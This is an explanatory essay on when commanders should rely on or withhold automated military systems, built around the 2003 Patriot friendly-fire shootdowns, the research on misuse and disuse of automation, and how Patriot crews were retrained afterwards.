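# Autonomous military systems after a mission changes: using them where they fail and withholding them where they would help

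## Operating envelopes and the two ways of misjudging them

Armed forces have for decades used machines that carry out part of a military task without a person directing each step. Missile batteries can fire at incoming missiles on their own, guns on warships do the same at shorter range, some drones keep flying toward a target after losing their radio link, and software picks out possible targets from more imagery than any staff could look through. Each of these systems works only under some conditions, and a mission can change partway through in ways that move a system out of those conditions or into them. Commanders must then decide, often quickly and on poor information, whether to use the system. They can err by relying on one that has stopped working or by holding back one that would have saved lives.

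### Automation, autonomy and the envelope

Thomas Sheridan, an engineer who studied how people supervise machines, defined automation as the automatic operation of a device or process in place of human observation, decision or effort. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005) applied his work to air defence in *The Human Side of Automation*. Autonomy is harder to define, and the Defense Science Board, which gives the US Secretary of Defense independent advice, has tried twice. Its *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) describes autonomy as a capability that lets some action of a system be automatic or, within programmed boundaries, "self-governing". The Defense Science Board (2016) distinguished automation from autonomy more clearly, calling a system automated if it only follows fixed rules and autonomous if it can put together and choose among courses of action to reach a goal. By that test,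 many air-defence weapons would probably count as automated. The distinction matters little here, because both kinds of system have limits and problems begin when a mission exceeds them.

Sheridan also arranged automation on a ten-step scale, from a computer that offers no help to one that acts and ignores the operator. Two steps near the middle correspond roughly to settings on real weapons: semi-automatic mode, in which the weapon fires only if a person authorises it, and automatic mode, in which it fires unless a person stops it. Sheridan's main question about switching between such settings was when to hand control to the computer and when to take it back. Hawley and colleagues gave the example of a missile operator who switches from semi-automatic to automatic because a ballistic missile is on its way. The 2012 Defense Science Board task force disliked such scales, partly because they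 suggest that a system can stay at one level for an entire mission.

An operating envelope is the set of conditions under which a force uses a system or intends to use it. It includes the environment (weather, terrain, and air or sea traffic), the targets, the enemy's behaviour, how long and over what area the system runs, its communications, and the crew's size, training and fatigue. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) describes a narrow envelope for Goalkeeper, a naval gun made by Thales that shoots down missiles close to the ship. Navies use its autonomous mode only in open water and against fast incoming missiles, where targets are easy to identify and falling debris does less harm. The gun works just as well in a busy harbour, but most of the reasons for using its autonomous mode no longer apply there.

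Engineers record the conditions in which a system is designed to work as its operational design domain, or ODD, a term that official rules have since adopted. Van Diggelen and colleagues add a moral version, which covers the conditions in which a system behaves acceptably given its design. They acknowledge that some systems may have no such conditions.

### Tested conditions and workable ones

A system's tested envelope is the set of conditions under which someone has shown that it works. Its viable envelope is the set of conditions under which it works well enough for the task, whether or not anyone has tested them. If the two were the same, a commander could decide when to use the system by following the engineers' document.

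In war they diverge, mainly because of the enemy. The 2016 Defense Science Board study pointed out that commercial developers can often arrange the surroundings to suit the machine and seldom face an intelligent opponent trying to defeat it, whereas military developers must expect deception and direct attack. In 2012 the Board had warned that most American experience with unmanned systems came from skies where nobody challenged US air superiority, and it named jamming and cyber-attack as weaknesses. If a drone has flown thousands of hours in such skies, one new jammer can make it useless over the same ground, in the same weather and at the same height. Its flight record is still accurate, but only for missions against an opponent without a jammer.

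A system can also change by learning while in service. The 2016 study warned that the checks such a system passed before entering service will eventually no longer cover its behavior.

The opposite case, a system that works where nobody has tested it, was common in the American wars after 2001. The 2012 task force noted "with admiration" that deployed troops had adapted unmanned systems to uses that were not in the official requirements and that the engineers had not foreseen. It also reported that the autonomy then in the field had bypassed formal testing because of the urgency of the wars. A commander who refused everything untested would have had very little to use. These adaptations are good evidence that a viable envelope can be wider than the tested one, but weak evidence of how often it is, because failed improvisations tend to be forgotten while successful ones get passed on. Some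 of the successes also needed extra staff to work around the machines' limits.

A commander who treats the tested envelope as the viable one may therefore both trust the system after an enemy has found its weakness and refuse to use it where it would have helped. The 2016 study distinguishes two ways of supervising the machine. A person "in the loop" confirms its actions and blocks any that fall outside its design limits or the planned context, while a person "on the loop" steps in as needed and may allow such an action to take an unplanned opportunity. Blocking these actions better protects against misplaced trust, but it does nothing to prevent a commander from refusing to use the system where it would help.

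People have to infer the viable envelope from signs. The 2016 study recommended building machines that detect and report when conditions no longer match their design assumptions. Ice on a wing or a jammed radio link is comparatively easy to detect. A false satellite-navigation signal is harder to detect because the receiver keeps reporting a position, and an enemy has good reason to prefer that kind of interference.

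Falling back on human control is not a safe default either. Van Diggelen and colleagues give three reasons why armed forces want autonomy. The link to a remote operator may fail, events may move too fast for a person, and there may be too few people to steer all the machines. Heavy jamming or a mass attack may well push a system beyond anything its testers tried, but it also makes human control less effective, so the system has to be compared with human control under those same conditions.

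### Misuse and disuse

Parasuraman and Riley gave the two errors their standard names in a 1997 review of research on how people use automation. Misuse is relying on automation where it should not be relied on, and disuse is failing to rely on it where it would do better than the alternative. They added a third term, abuse, for when designers and managers automate a function without regard to the effect on the people who have to run it. Abuse can make both misuse and disuse by operators more likely.

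Lee and See's later review, *Trust in automation* (2004), gives civilian examples of misuse and disuse. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* misused a navigation system that had malfunctioned, letting the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers and lost much of the benefit these could have brought.

In *A Framework of Automation Use*, a US Army Research Laboratory report, Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues (2001) tie both misuse and disuse to the choice a rational person would make: rely on the aid when that maximises gains or minimises losses, and otherwise ignore it. Neither term therefore implies a bad outcome. A captain who leaves a working defence off may be guilty of disuse even if no attack comes, and a crew may be right to rely on a machine with a poor record if their own record is worse.

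Parasuraman and Riley traced much disuse of automation to false alarms, which are frequent when whoever sets the alarm's sensitivity ignores how often the danger really occurs (the base rate). Suppose a warning system catches 99 of every 100 attacks and sounds falsely in one of every 100 quiet hours. If an attack comes in one hour out of 1,000, only about one alarm in eleven is real, and the crew will soon stop listening. If the mission then changes and attacks come in one hour out of 100, half the alarms are real, but the crew may well keep ignoring them out of habit.

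Three further terms describe how people and machines arrive at these errors.

- **Automation bias** is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. In December 1995 the crew of an American Airlines jet approaching Cali, in Colombia, took the first radio beacon on the flight computer's list, which was near Bogotá and behind them, and the aircraft turned toward it and hit a mountain.
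- **Brittleness** is a system's tendency to fail sharply when it meets unusual or ambiguous situations. Patriot missile batteries in the 2003 Iraq war destroyed ballistic missiles in automatic mode, and yet, as Hawley and colleagues report, misclassified tracks on their radars led to attacks on friendly forces.
- **Calibrated trust** is reliance that rises and falls with the system's real reliability in the situation at hand. An officer would show it by leaving a ship's gun in automatic on the open sea and taking it out of automatic as friendly helicopters came in to land.

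Lee and See distinguish trust that is right on average from trust that keeps up with events. They call trust "temporally specific" when it follows moment-to-moment changes in what the machine can do, including changes caused by the situation rather than by a fault in the machine. This matters when missions change, because a crew without temporally specific trust may judge the system by what it could do before the change.

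### When to switch on an automatic defence

For one kind of system, a defence that a crew can set to fire by itself, a line of arithmetic expresses the whole problem. Take a fixed stretch of time, say an hour. Let *q* be the chance of an attack in that hour, *A* the loss if the attack meets no defence, and *r* the share of that loss which the system prevents. Let *m* be the chance that the system hits a friend, and *F* the loss if it does. With the system off, the expected loss is *qA*. With it on, the expected loss is *q*(1 − *r*)*A* + *mF*. Switching on is better when it makes the total smaller, which reduces to:

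*q · r · A > m · F*

Sheridan and Parasuraman proposed a criterion of this type in *Human versus automation in responding to failures* (2000). They compared a person with a machine using each one's rates of misses and false alarms, the harms and benefits of each outcome, and the prior probability that something is wrong.

All the numbers in the table are invented. *A* is 100 and *F* is 50 throughout.

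| Situation | *q* | *r* | *m* | *q·r·A* | *m·F* | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet patrol | 0.001 | 0.8 | 0.002 | 0.08 | 0.1 | Hold |
| Attack has become likelier | 0.01 | 0.8 | 0.002 | 0.8 | 0.1 | Use |
| Same threat, friendly aircraft now overhead | 0.01 | 0.8 | 0.02 | 0.8 | 1.0 | Hold |
| Same threat, enemy has learned to get past | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.002 | 0.05 | 0.1 | Hold |

The system stops the same share of attacks and endangers friends at the same rate in the first two rows, but an attack is ten times more likely in the second, so the right decision changes from keeping the system off to turning it on. The break-even point is *q* = 0.00125, or an attack in one hour out of 800. A crew that correctly learned to keep the system off on quiet patrols should therefore change that habit when attacks become more frequent than this.

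The third row describes a familiar worry in air defence. In *Who Goes There* (1993), the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment identified fratricide, an attack that hits one's own or allied forces, as the main constraint on using fighters and air-defence missiles in the same area. Better ways of telling friend from foe would lower *m* and so allow tactics that are now too dangerous.

The rule compares automatic mode with no defence at all, which overstates its benefit, because the alternative is usually a crew firing in semi-automatic mode. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the crew alone prevents 0.6 of the loss and hits a friend with probability 0.0005. Automatic mode then prevents only an extra 0.2 of the loss to weigh against its extra risk, and the break-even value of *q* triples to 0.00375. If so many missiles arrive together that the crew could prevent only 0.1 of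 the loss, the break-even value falls to about 0.001. A good crew is therefore a reason to leave automatic mode off, unless the attack would overwhelm the crew.

Nobody in the field will know these quantities precisely. An intelligence officer may have a view on *q*, the engineers on *r* and the people who manage the airspace on *m*, but the person at the switch may not hear from any of them in time. *A* and *F* put the deaths of one's own crew and of friendly pilots on a single scale, which requires a moral judgement, and the rule leaves out civilians and the law. It is still useful for locating a disagreement, because two officers who differ over the switch may agree about the machine but disagree about the enemy.

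### What the Defense Science Board found

The 2012 Defense Science Board task force found both errors in the Department of Defense at the same time. It concluded that existing designs could produce brittle platforms and that new failure modes had already contributed to deaths from friendly fire. It also found that forces were underusing proven autonomous functions, such as automated take-off and landing, route planning, and automatic return to base when communications fail. The finding of underuse deserves slightly less weight because the Pentagon had asked the task force to look for ways to use autonomy more aggressively.

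The task force argued that brittleness had held back the benefits of autonomy. It attributed this brittleness partly to designers tuning systems for precise results in situations they understand, which makes the systems less resilient in other situations. Commanders were badly placed to see this. The task force wrote that the trade-offs in bringing autonomy into a mission were "not well understood" and could have unintended consequences in operations. Troops had often first learned to use the systems in combat, because the rush to deploy them left little time for exercises. Commanders and operators came to doubt that autonomous functions would work as intended "in all situations". No system with a limited operating envelope can do that, so people who insist on it will leave useful systems switched off.

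The two studies emphasize different remedies. The 2012 task force recommended training that would "explicitly build trust" in autonomous systems. That is a sensible way to reduce disuse, but if the systems are brittle, more trust will also increase misuse. In 2016 the Defense Science Board still wanted the Pentagon to adopt autonomy faster, but it now warned that both too much trust and too little would lead to misapplication. It wanted operators to be able to tell, during a mission, whether a machine was still within its "envelope of competence".

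## Patriot missile batteries in Iraq, 2003

Patriot is the US Army's main weapon against aircraft and ballistic missiles. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, its crews trusted it too much and shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. The Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, then restricted them so tightly that they would have had trouble stopping any missile. Much of the problem came from an automatic mode that engineers had borrowed from a weapon designed for nuclear war.

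### From Safeguard to the Scuds

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, began working on Patriot in the late 1970s. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) recalls learning from an engineer at the main contractor that the logic of the automatic mode came from Safeguard. Safeguard was the first American defence against ballistic missiles to enter service, and the United States deployed it briefly in the 1970s before trading it away in an arms-control treaty. Once Safeguard had permission to engage, its computers ran most of the battle. Hawley considers that a reasonable design for meeting the opening salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space, where fewer objects could be mistaken for a warhead and people would accept risks they would refuse in any other war.

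Patriot engages targets at lower altitudes, in airspace it shares with friendly aircraft, where it is much easier to mistake one object for another. Its semi-automatic mode went only slightly beyond Hawk, the Army's older air-defence missile. The automatic mode was a far bigger change and nearly all-or-nothing. It gave operators few points at which they could influence the computer's choices during an engagement, which Hawley calls "decision leverage points".

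Before Patriot entered service in January 1984, some people in the Army wanted automatic mode to be the preferred way of operating it. Studies that Hawley worked on indicated that the automatic logic was too brittle for use against ordinary aircraft, and the Army's first guidance told crews not to use the mode. It stayed in the computer because it was available from Safeguard and because some Cold War emergency might require it. The 1984 guidance therefore permitted much less than the system could do, and nothing that happened later suggests that it was too restrictive for aircraft.

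Upgrades from 1988 onward gave Patriot a limited ability to hit a new kind of target, short-range ballistic missiles. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq fired Scuds, which are crude missiles of this type. Engaging them is too fast and complicated for people to take part in each step, so crews switched to automatic mode. Hawley accepts that such targets need more automation than the semi-automatic mode provides, but he objects to the lesson the Army drew. Although there were anecdotes of near misses with friendly aircraft, no Patriot hit one, and the Army came home "very full of itself" and ready to rely on automatic mode in general.

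The Patriot's 1991 record did not justify that much confidence. According to *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, a republished NBC News report, the military and the manufacturer Raytheon claimed success rates of up to 80 percent, but Congress's General Accounting Office later found that Patriots had intercepted no more than four of 47 Scuds. In the last days of the war, a Patriot battery failed to stop a Scud that hit a barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. *Machine Failing*, an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, traces the failure to a timing error that grew as the computer ran. Specialists knew of the error and had written a fix, but they gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long without a restart.

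In 1992 Hawley urged the Army to be careful with automatic mode and wrote the working paper that later became *The Human Side of Automation*, but he "got nowhere". The Army later reduced both the experience and the training of its crews. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a study of the Army's programme for fitting equipment to its users, Hawley (2007) adds that a series of operational tests had exposed errors in how Patriot classified objects. Developers did not fully fix the errors, and operator training and tactical procedures never covered them. Everyone assumed that operators would catch the mistakes, and no test checked whether they could. Hawley had given the warning himself, which may have coloured his account, but the tests took place years before the war.

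### How the two modes work

An engagement goes through the same steps in both modes until the moment of firing.

1. The radar detects an object, and the computer opens a track, which is a running record of the object's position and movement.
2. The computer classifies the track by its flight profile and other signs, including whether the object answers an electronic query known as IFF (identification friend or foe). It may label the track an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on a radar's own emissions.
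3. The crew adds what the computer lacks, such as knowledge of friendly flights, and applies the rules of engagement.
4. In semi-automatic mode the battery now waits for an operator's approval, and in automatic mode it does not.
5. An operator can still abort the missile in flight.

Two soldiers do this work in the battery's Engagement Control Station, a cabin on a truck. At the battalion command post above them, an officer called the tactical director coordinates several batteries. An Air Force authority above the battalion grants permission to fire. Launchers in standby cannot fire, whatever mode the battery is in, until someone brings them to ready.

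The screen shows the same label in semi-automatic and automatic mode. A crew that authorises every shot the label seems to justify will get nearly the same results in either mode, only more slowly in semi-automatic. Hawley similarly writes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated.

### The Tornado

According to the Defense Science Board's (2005) summary of its study of Patriot in the war, the system's narrow assignment was to stop ballistic missiles. It had no role against aircraft, but it could defend itself against anti-radiation missiles. The coalition deployed about 60 batteries, up to 40 of them American.

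In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, a Royal Air Force Tornado was the second of a pair returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. It had just begun its descent and was a little below 18,000 feet. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the RAF inquiry, a US Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They queried the track by IFF (identification friend or foe) and got no answer. The track met all the computer's criteria, so they fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed. The missile killed the pilot and the navigator instantly.

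The Tornado did not reply because its IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit instruments might not have shown. Ground crew had checked the encrypted part of the system before the engines started and found it working. The RAF had a procedure for aircraft whose IFF had failed, but a crew could follow it only if they knew about the failure. The inquiry concluded that an encrypted reply would have prevented the engagement.

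The American classification criteria were very broad. They were based on the many anti-radiation missiles available around the world, and a Tornado descending toward its base matched them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have. This was probably the easiest error to correct in advance, since it needed no new equipment and no quick thinking during an engagement. The crew's training likewise concentrated on generic threats and gave little attention to Iraqi ones or to recognising false alarms.

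The battery was also still waiting for its communications equipment from the United States, so it reached battalion headquarters through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery and had no access to the wider air picture. Perhaps for the same reason, it had not loaded the codes for the simpler, unencrypted IFF that all coalition aircraft used. The inquiry counted the missing codes as a contributory factor, although they probably would not have helped if the Tornado's IFF had lost power altogether.

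Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The inquiry found that if this crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. How long they could have waited is uncertain. The Ministry of Defence says they had about one minute to decide, Hawley wrote in 2007 that they had less than ten seconds, and The Cove, an Australian Army website, gives three minutes from classification to destruction. The three minutes may cover a longer period, but the other two figures both describe the time for deciding, and they conflict. The crew could have radioed the neighbouring battery in a minute but not in ten seconds.

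Officials judged the crew leniently. US Central Command, which ran the war, found that they had fired in "perceived self-defense", within the rules and without negligence (*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004). The British defence minister Ivor Caplin told Parliament that "no single cause was to blame" (Caplin, 2004).

### Standby and the F/A-18

Commanders responded to the loss of the Tornado by having batteries put their launchers in standby. The batteries could stay in automatic mode, ready for a ballistic missile, but could not fire until someone brought a launcher to ready. Hawley believes that commanders wanted a "second look" before each shot. This quick fix had some merit because it restored a human action between the system's classification of a target and the launch. Unfortunately, bringing a launcher to "ready" sounded like preparation, even though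 it could allow a battery in automatic mode to fire.

Friendly aircraft and Patriot crews were by now a danger to each other. Two days after the Tornado was shot down, an American F-16 pilot fired at a Patriot battery because he believed its radar had targeted him, damaging the radar but injuring no one.

The batteries also displayed false missile tracks, and many people knew about it. Robert Riggs, a Dallas television reporter who travelled with a Patriot battalion in Kuwait and then into Iraq, describes in *Blue On Blue* (2004) how false tracks appeared on its screens in the weeks before the invasion. Once, a Raytheon employee threw open the door of the operations centre and yelled at the soldiers not to shoot. They told Riggs they had nearly brought down a Navy F-18. The battalion commander demanded an explanation from Raytheon. Raytheon's trainer could not reproduce the false tracks,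 so crews could not practise dealing with them. An officer sent daily reports up the chain of command. A battery in Jordan had seen false tracks even earlier, but the Army later admitted in an internal report that nobody had told Patriot units in Kuwait.

Just after midnight on 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying his F/A-18 back from a bombing mission over south-central Iraq. Below him, Patriot batteries were protecting the Army's advance through the Karbala Gap, where intelligence officers had predicted heavy attacks with chemical warheads. Riggs had left the unit by then and relies on unnamed Army sources for what followed. Echo Battery's radar screens showed a ballistic missile launched from inside Iraq and due to hit the battery's own position. The track looked unlike any false track the crews had seen, and the display indicated that several batteries were tracking the missile.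 The track also appeared at the battalion command post.

The tactical director ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, he meant only to prepare. But he either did not know or had forgotten that his batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles. In that mode, a launcher at ready fires at a missile track unless somebody intervenes. Two interceptors launched before the crew could open the display that would have shown whether the target was flying at the speed of a missile or an aircraft. They destroyed White's jet and killed him, and the crews celebrated because they thought they had intercepted a missile.

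Accounts differ on what the radar had detected. Central Command concluded that two batteries had misidentified the F/A-18 as an incoming missile. In Hawley's account, electromagnetic interference alone produced the track. The interceptor was a PAC-3, a newer type that switches on its own seeker near the target and destroys it by direct collision. There was no missile, and the seeker found White's aircraft. *Machine Failing* connects the two accounts by arguing that when several Patriot radars stood close together and followed the same aircraft, their pulses could produce a false missile track. If that is right, the agreement between batteries was poor confirmation, though it must have been very persuasive in the cabin, because the same interference could have produced the false track on all of them.

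Other crews held their fire. About 100 miles to the south, the symbol for White's wingman also changed to a ballistic missile on Alpha Battery's screens, and Alpha had orders to launch. Its officers had more time because they were further to the rear, so they examined the flight data and did not fire. The next day, Echo's screens showed fifteen ballistic missiles at once while the battery was out of contact with its battalion. Riggs reports that Echo had the authority to shoot but that its officers no longer trusted the system. His sources believe the fifteen tracks were friendly aircraft. None of the battalion's data recorders had been working, so much of this account relies on memory.

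### The Air Force takes over the decision

After a Patriot shot down the F/A-18, the Air Force withdrew Patriot units' authority to engage, even in self-defence. A battery could now fire only when the Air Force controlling authority specifically allowed it. A ballistic missile often arrives before a battery can get permission, so in Hawley's view the order took Patriot "out of the fight". No Patriot fired again during the invasion, and "luckily" no more ballistic missiles came. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in place.

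Hawley has a strong case about the timing. The Army was still fighting its way toward Baghdad, and before the war intelligence officers had predicted chemical attacks along the route. If an Iraqi missile had arrived, a Patriot battery might have had to wait for a telephone call before firing, even though the system had just stopped nine such missiles. The Air Force had a case too. The day after White's death, fifteen false missiles appeared on one battery's screens, and the battery fired no interceptors only because its crew refused to believe the missiles were real. Nobody had fixed the fault, and the precaution adopted after the Tornado was shot down had helped cause the loss of the F/A-18.

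There were options between these positions. The Air Force could have stopped batteries from firing at suspected anti-radiation missiles, which is what the Tornado was mistaken for, and still let them defend against ballistic missiles. The Army could have required crews to check a track's speed before bringing any launcher to ready, as Alpha Battery in effect did. Either step would have given up less protection than the order did, though the speed check takes seconds that a battery close to the launch point may not have.

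### Competing explanations

The Defense Science Board put identification equipment first. The encrypted IFF "performed very poorly" in the war, as it had in many exercises, and the Board could not understand why there had never been enough support to fix it properly. IFF failure explains much of the Tornado shootdown but less of the F/A-18 shootdown, because if the track came from interference, a perfect IFF set on White's aircraft would not necessarily have removed it.

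Classification software was at fault in both cases. In March, its criteria were too broad, and it classified a real aircraft as a missile. In April, the computer reported a missile that did not exist, based on either interference or an aircraft that several radars were following. The Board also criticised the Army for relying on a largely automatic protocol and operators who had learned to trust the software. It called this a "poor match" for the conditions of the war and recommended more operator control.

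The Army's board of inquiry criticised training built on "rote drills" and judged Patriot too lethal for soldiers trained to such a limited standard. It also recommended a formal reprimand for the tactical director, who in its view had enough evidence to abort the interceptors after launch. Hawley calls that hindsight and thinks the crews did what the Army had taught them to do. Ricks (2004) reported in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* that Central Command eventually decided no disciplinary action was warranted. The Ministry of Defence describes the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado as fully trained, while a *Times* report reproduced by the AI Incident Database calls them inexperienced, and both descriptions may well be accurate.

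The Board's remaining explanation is weak command links. It found that a battery could be "very much alone", and that even its closest link, to battalion headquarters, was sometimes poor. Better links might have saved the Tornado, since a crew that could see the whole air picture would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft whose IFF had failed. The explanation fits the F/A-18 case poorly, because the link to battalion worked. The battalion saw the same false track and sent the order that caused the missiles to fire, so more communication would have helped only if it had brought in different information.

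*Machine Failing* traces the accidents to the way the Pentagon bought the software. Raytheon developed it in a fixed sequence that left soldiers' views until nearly the end, when changes were expensive. The article favours this explanation over two established theories, one that accidents are unavoidable in complex systems whose parts react to one another quickly, and the other that experienced, well-run organisations can prevent them. It concedes that the false tracks fit the first theory, because they would have been hard to predict during development. By April 2003, however, soldiers had been seeing the false tracks for weeks, so nobody needed to predict them.

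The article also casts doubt on whether more experienced operators could have prevented much, given how little time and information they had. Alpha Battery's case is some evidence against that view. Its officers had the same machine, a similar false track and an order to fire, and they caught the error by checking the flight data. They had more time than Echo's crew, so the two cases are far from equivalent, but the comparison suggests that crews with a minute to spare and a reason for doubt could catch at least some of the errors. The acquisition story is still a persuasive explanation of why so much depended on the crews.

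### How many engagements

Published fratricide figures for the war disagree, mostly because they count different things. In the 2007 study, Hawley counted 11 engagements by US Patriot units, nine against ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft, which makes 18 percent fratricide. The Defense Science Board also reports nine missile engagements, eight of them confirmed successes and one probable, but it lists three fratricide incidents because it includes the F-16 that fired on a Patriot radar. *Machine Failing* counts all three incidents among 12 engagements, which gives 25 percent. The 18 percent figure is the better measure of how often Patriot shot at the wrong thing, since the Patriot battery was the target in the third incident.

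NBC reported that Central Command officials credited Patriots with intercepting at least 10 of the 17 missiles that Iraq fired at Kuwait. The Board's count of nine includes only missiles that threatened areas Patriot had orders to defend. That explains most of the gap between nine and 17, but not the tenth interception, which might come from an early count or a battery from another coalition country. NBC also reported that 22 Patriots were fired. These are individual interceptors, and would come to two for each of Hawley's 11 engagements.

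The choice of denominator matters even more. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and Patriots shot down two aircraft, or one per 20,500 sorties. A pilot could reasonably call that a small risk, but an officer deciding whether to believe a missile symbol needs to know what fraction of such symbols are real missiles.

### What a missile alarm was worth

Suppose that a classifier labels 99 percent of missiles correctly and mislabels 0.1 percent of friendly aircraft as missiles. These error rates are illustrative, and Patriot's real ones may be quite different. If *s* is the share of missiles it catches, *f* the share of aircraft it mislabels and *N* the number of friendly aircraft for each missile, then the chance that an alarm is real is:

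*s* / (*s* + *f · N*)

| Friendly aircraft for each missile | Chance that a missile alarm is real |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% |
| 100 | 91% |
| 1,000 | 50% |
| 4,000 | 20% |

In the top row, half of all tracks are missiles, roughly the heavy attack for which the Board thought Patriot's automatic protocol suitable. The bottom row uses the Board's ratio for Iraq, about 4,000 friendly sorties to one missile. The classifier is equally accurate in every row, but among 4,000 aircraft it raises four false alarms, and it almost always catches the one missile, so about one alarm in five is real. A crew trained for the top row and sent to Iraq would trust the classifier far too much, even if they correctly understood how it worked.

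For 99 percent of alarms to be real at the Iraqi ratio of aircraft to missiles, the classifier could mislabel only one aircraft in 400,000. Engineers are unlikely to reach that rate by tuning a single classifier. Adding a second check is easier, but it must be independent, since a second radar affected by the same interference adds almost nothing. If a speed check clears 99 of every 100 mislabelled aircraft and never rejects a real missile, the share of remaining alarms that are real rises from 20 percent to about 96 percent.

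Patriot crews did better than one in five, since nine of their 11 engagements were against real missiles. The true error rate may have been lower than 0.1 percent. People may also have discarded false alarms before they became engagements, as Alpha's officers did, and Riggs reports hundreds of false tracks. The ratio also varied over the month. An alarm was much more likely to be real during an Iraqi missile attack on a camp in Kuwait than on a night when many bombers were returning.

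A crew may still be right to fire on a 20 percent chance. A chemical warhead landing on thousands of soldiers could be worse than the loss of four aircraft, and a commander who believed the intelligence about the Karbala Gap might accept that loss to stop one. This reasoning is much weaker for shooting at a supposed anti-radiation missile, which threatens a radar and the people near it.

### Friendly fire in the Gulf in 2026

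Friendly fire has again brought down American aircraft, this time in the war with Iran that began in February 2026. CENTCOM confirmed in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) that Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three F-15E fighters on 2 March, local time, during an attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. All six crew members ejected safely. Valduga reports in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (2026) that the Congressional Research Service still listed the three jets as friendly-fire losses in September.

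Early reports pointed away from the missile batteries that the phrase "air defences" suggests. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* cited people familiar with the episode who suspected a Kuwaiti fighter and no longer thought ground fire the likelier cause. It was unclear whether the American jets had their IFF switched on. TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* relayed a *Wall Street Journal* account of a single Hornet firing three missiles as drones entered Kuwaiti airspace, but could not confirm it. If that account is correct, a pilot made the mistake, and the comparison with an automatic battery is weak. Both wars involved a crowded sky and a real attack under way, but neither Central Command's statement nor these reports establish that classification software or an automatic mode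 played any part.

On 4 December an American F-16 crashed near the coast of Oman after Iran launched drones and missiles toward shipping and US forces. The pilot ejected and survived. In a preliminary assessment, Central Command attributed the crash to "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft" (Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'*). A US official confirmed to the Associated Press that American forces had fired on the jet (Toropin, 2026, *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*). The full investigation was still under way.

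## How Patriot crews were retrained after 2003

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre at Fort Bliss in Texas, asked the Army Research Laboratory how to make Patriot crews alert at the right moment. Hawley recalls that Vane described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Vane had read the inquiries into the two shoot-downs and thought the crews had trusted the machine absolutely. Hawley, who had warned about automatic mode in 1992, led the team that answered him. They reported in October 2004 and spent the next five years helping the Army act on their advice.

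The Army changed Patriot's software, its procedures and some of its training. These changes provide only limited evidence about whether training can improve soldiers' judgement of when to trust a machine, mainly because the Army never gave most crews the training that Hawley's team recommended.

### Drills, short courses and expertise

In *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), Hawley traces the shoot-downs to decisions that engineers, trainers and commanders made years earlier. Engineers had automated every function they could and left operators to catch the computer's mistakes. Parasuraman and Riley would have called this an abuse of automation.

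The Army taught that job mostly through drills. Drills work well for moving a battery or setting up a launcher, where the steps always come in the same order, but in an air battle the order depends on what appears on the screen. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006), in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, point out that a trainee could meet the standard for every separate task and still be "clueless" about fighting the battle. Commanders also graded crews on the drills, so a crew that had mastered them had good reason to think it was ready for combat. Shukla (2026), in *Anatomy of a Fratricide*, quotes a Patriot platoon leader who thought the practice air battles were unrealistic because so much happened at once that soldiers learned only to react.

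Training was also short. Hawley and his co-authors estimated in 2006 that a new American officer could qualify to run a Patriot engagement after about eight months, and an enlisted assistant after about nine. An Israeli Patriot officer needed at least 31 months, and an American air traffic controller 28 to 40. As its standard, the laboratory used the psychologist Donald Norman's rule of thumb that a novice needs 5,000 hours of practice to become an entry-level expert.

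The Israeli figure includes general training for officers and long periods of ordinary service in a battery, so the gap in Patriot instruction is smaller than it looks. An Israeli sergeant could reach the senior assistant's grade in as little as ten months. During alerts, however, the Israelis put three officers in the cabin, while the Americans could staff theirs with people on their first posting. The US Army then tended to reassign those people before they became good at the job. Hawley attributes some of this turnover to the two wars then under way, but much of it to the Army's ordinary personnel system.

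Hawley's team recommended more "expertise" rather than simply more training. Soldiers with traditional Army training can follow procedures, but experts can think critically about a situation as it develops, using a large store of technical and tactical knowledge that takes coaching, experience on the job and, above all, time to acquire. Hawley and Mares (2007), in *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams*, explain the difference with a model from the psychologist Gary Klein. In this model, experts under time pressure usually recognise a pattern from earlier cases, recall what worked and quickly imagine how it would play out this time, rather than listing and weighing their options. Someone who has seen only routine tracks has no earlier case to compare with a strange one, and must rely mostly on the label on the screen.

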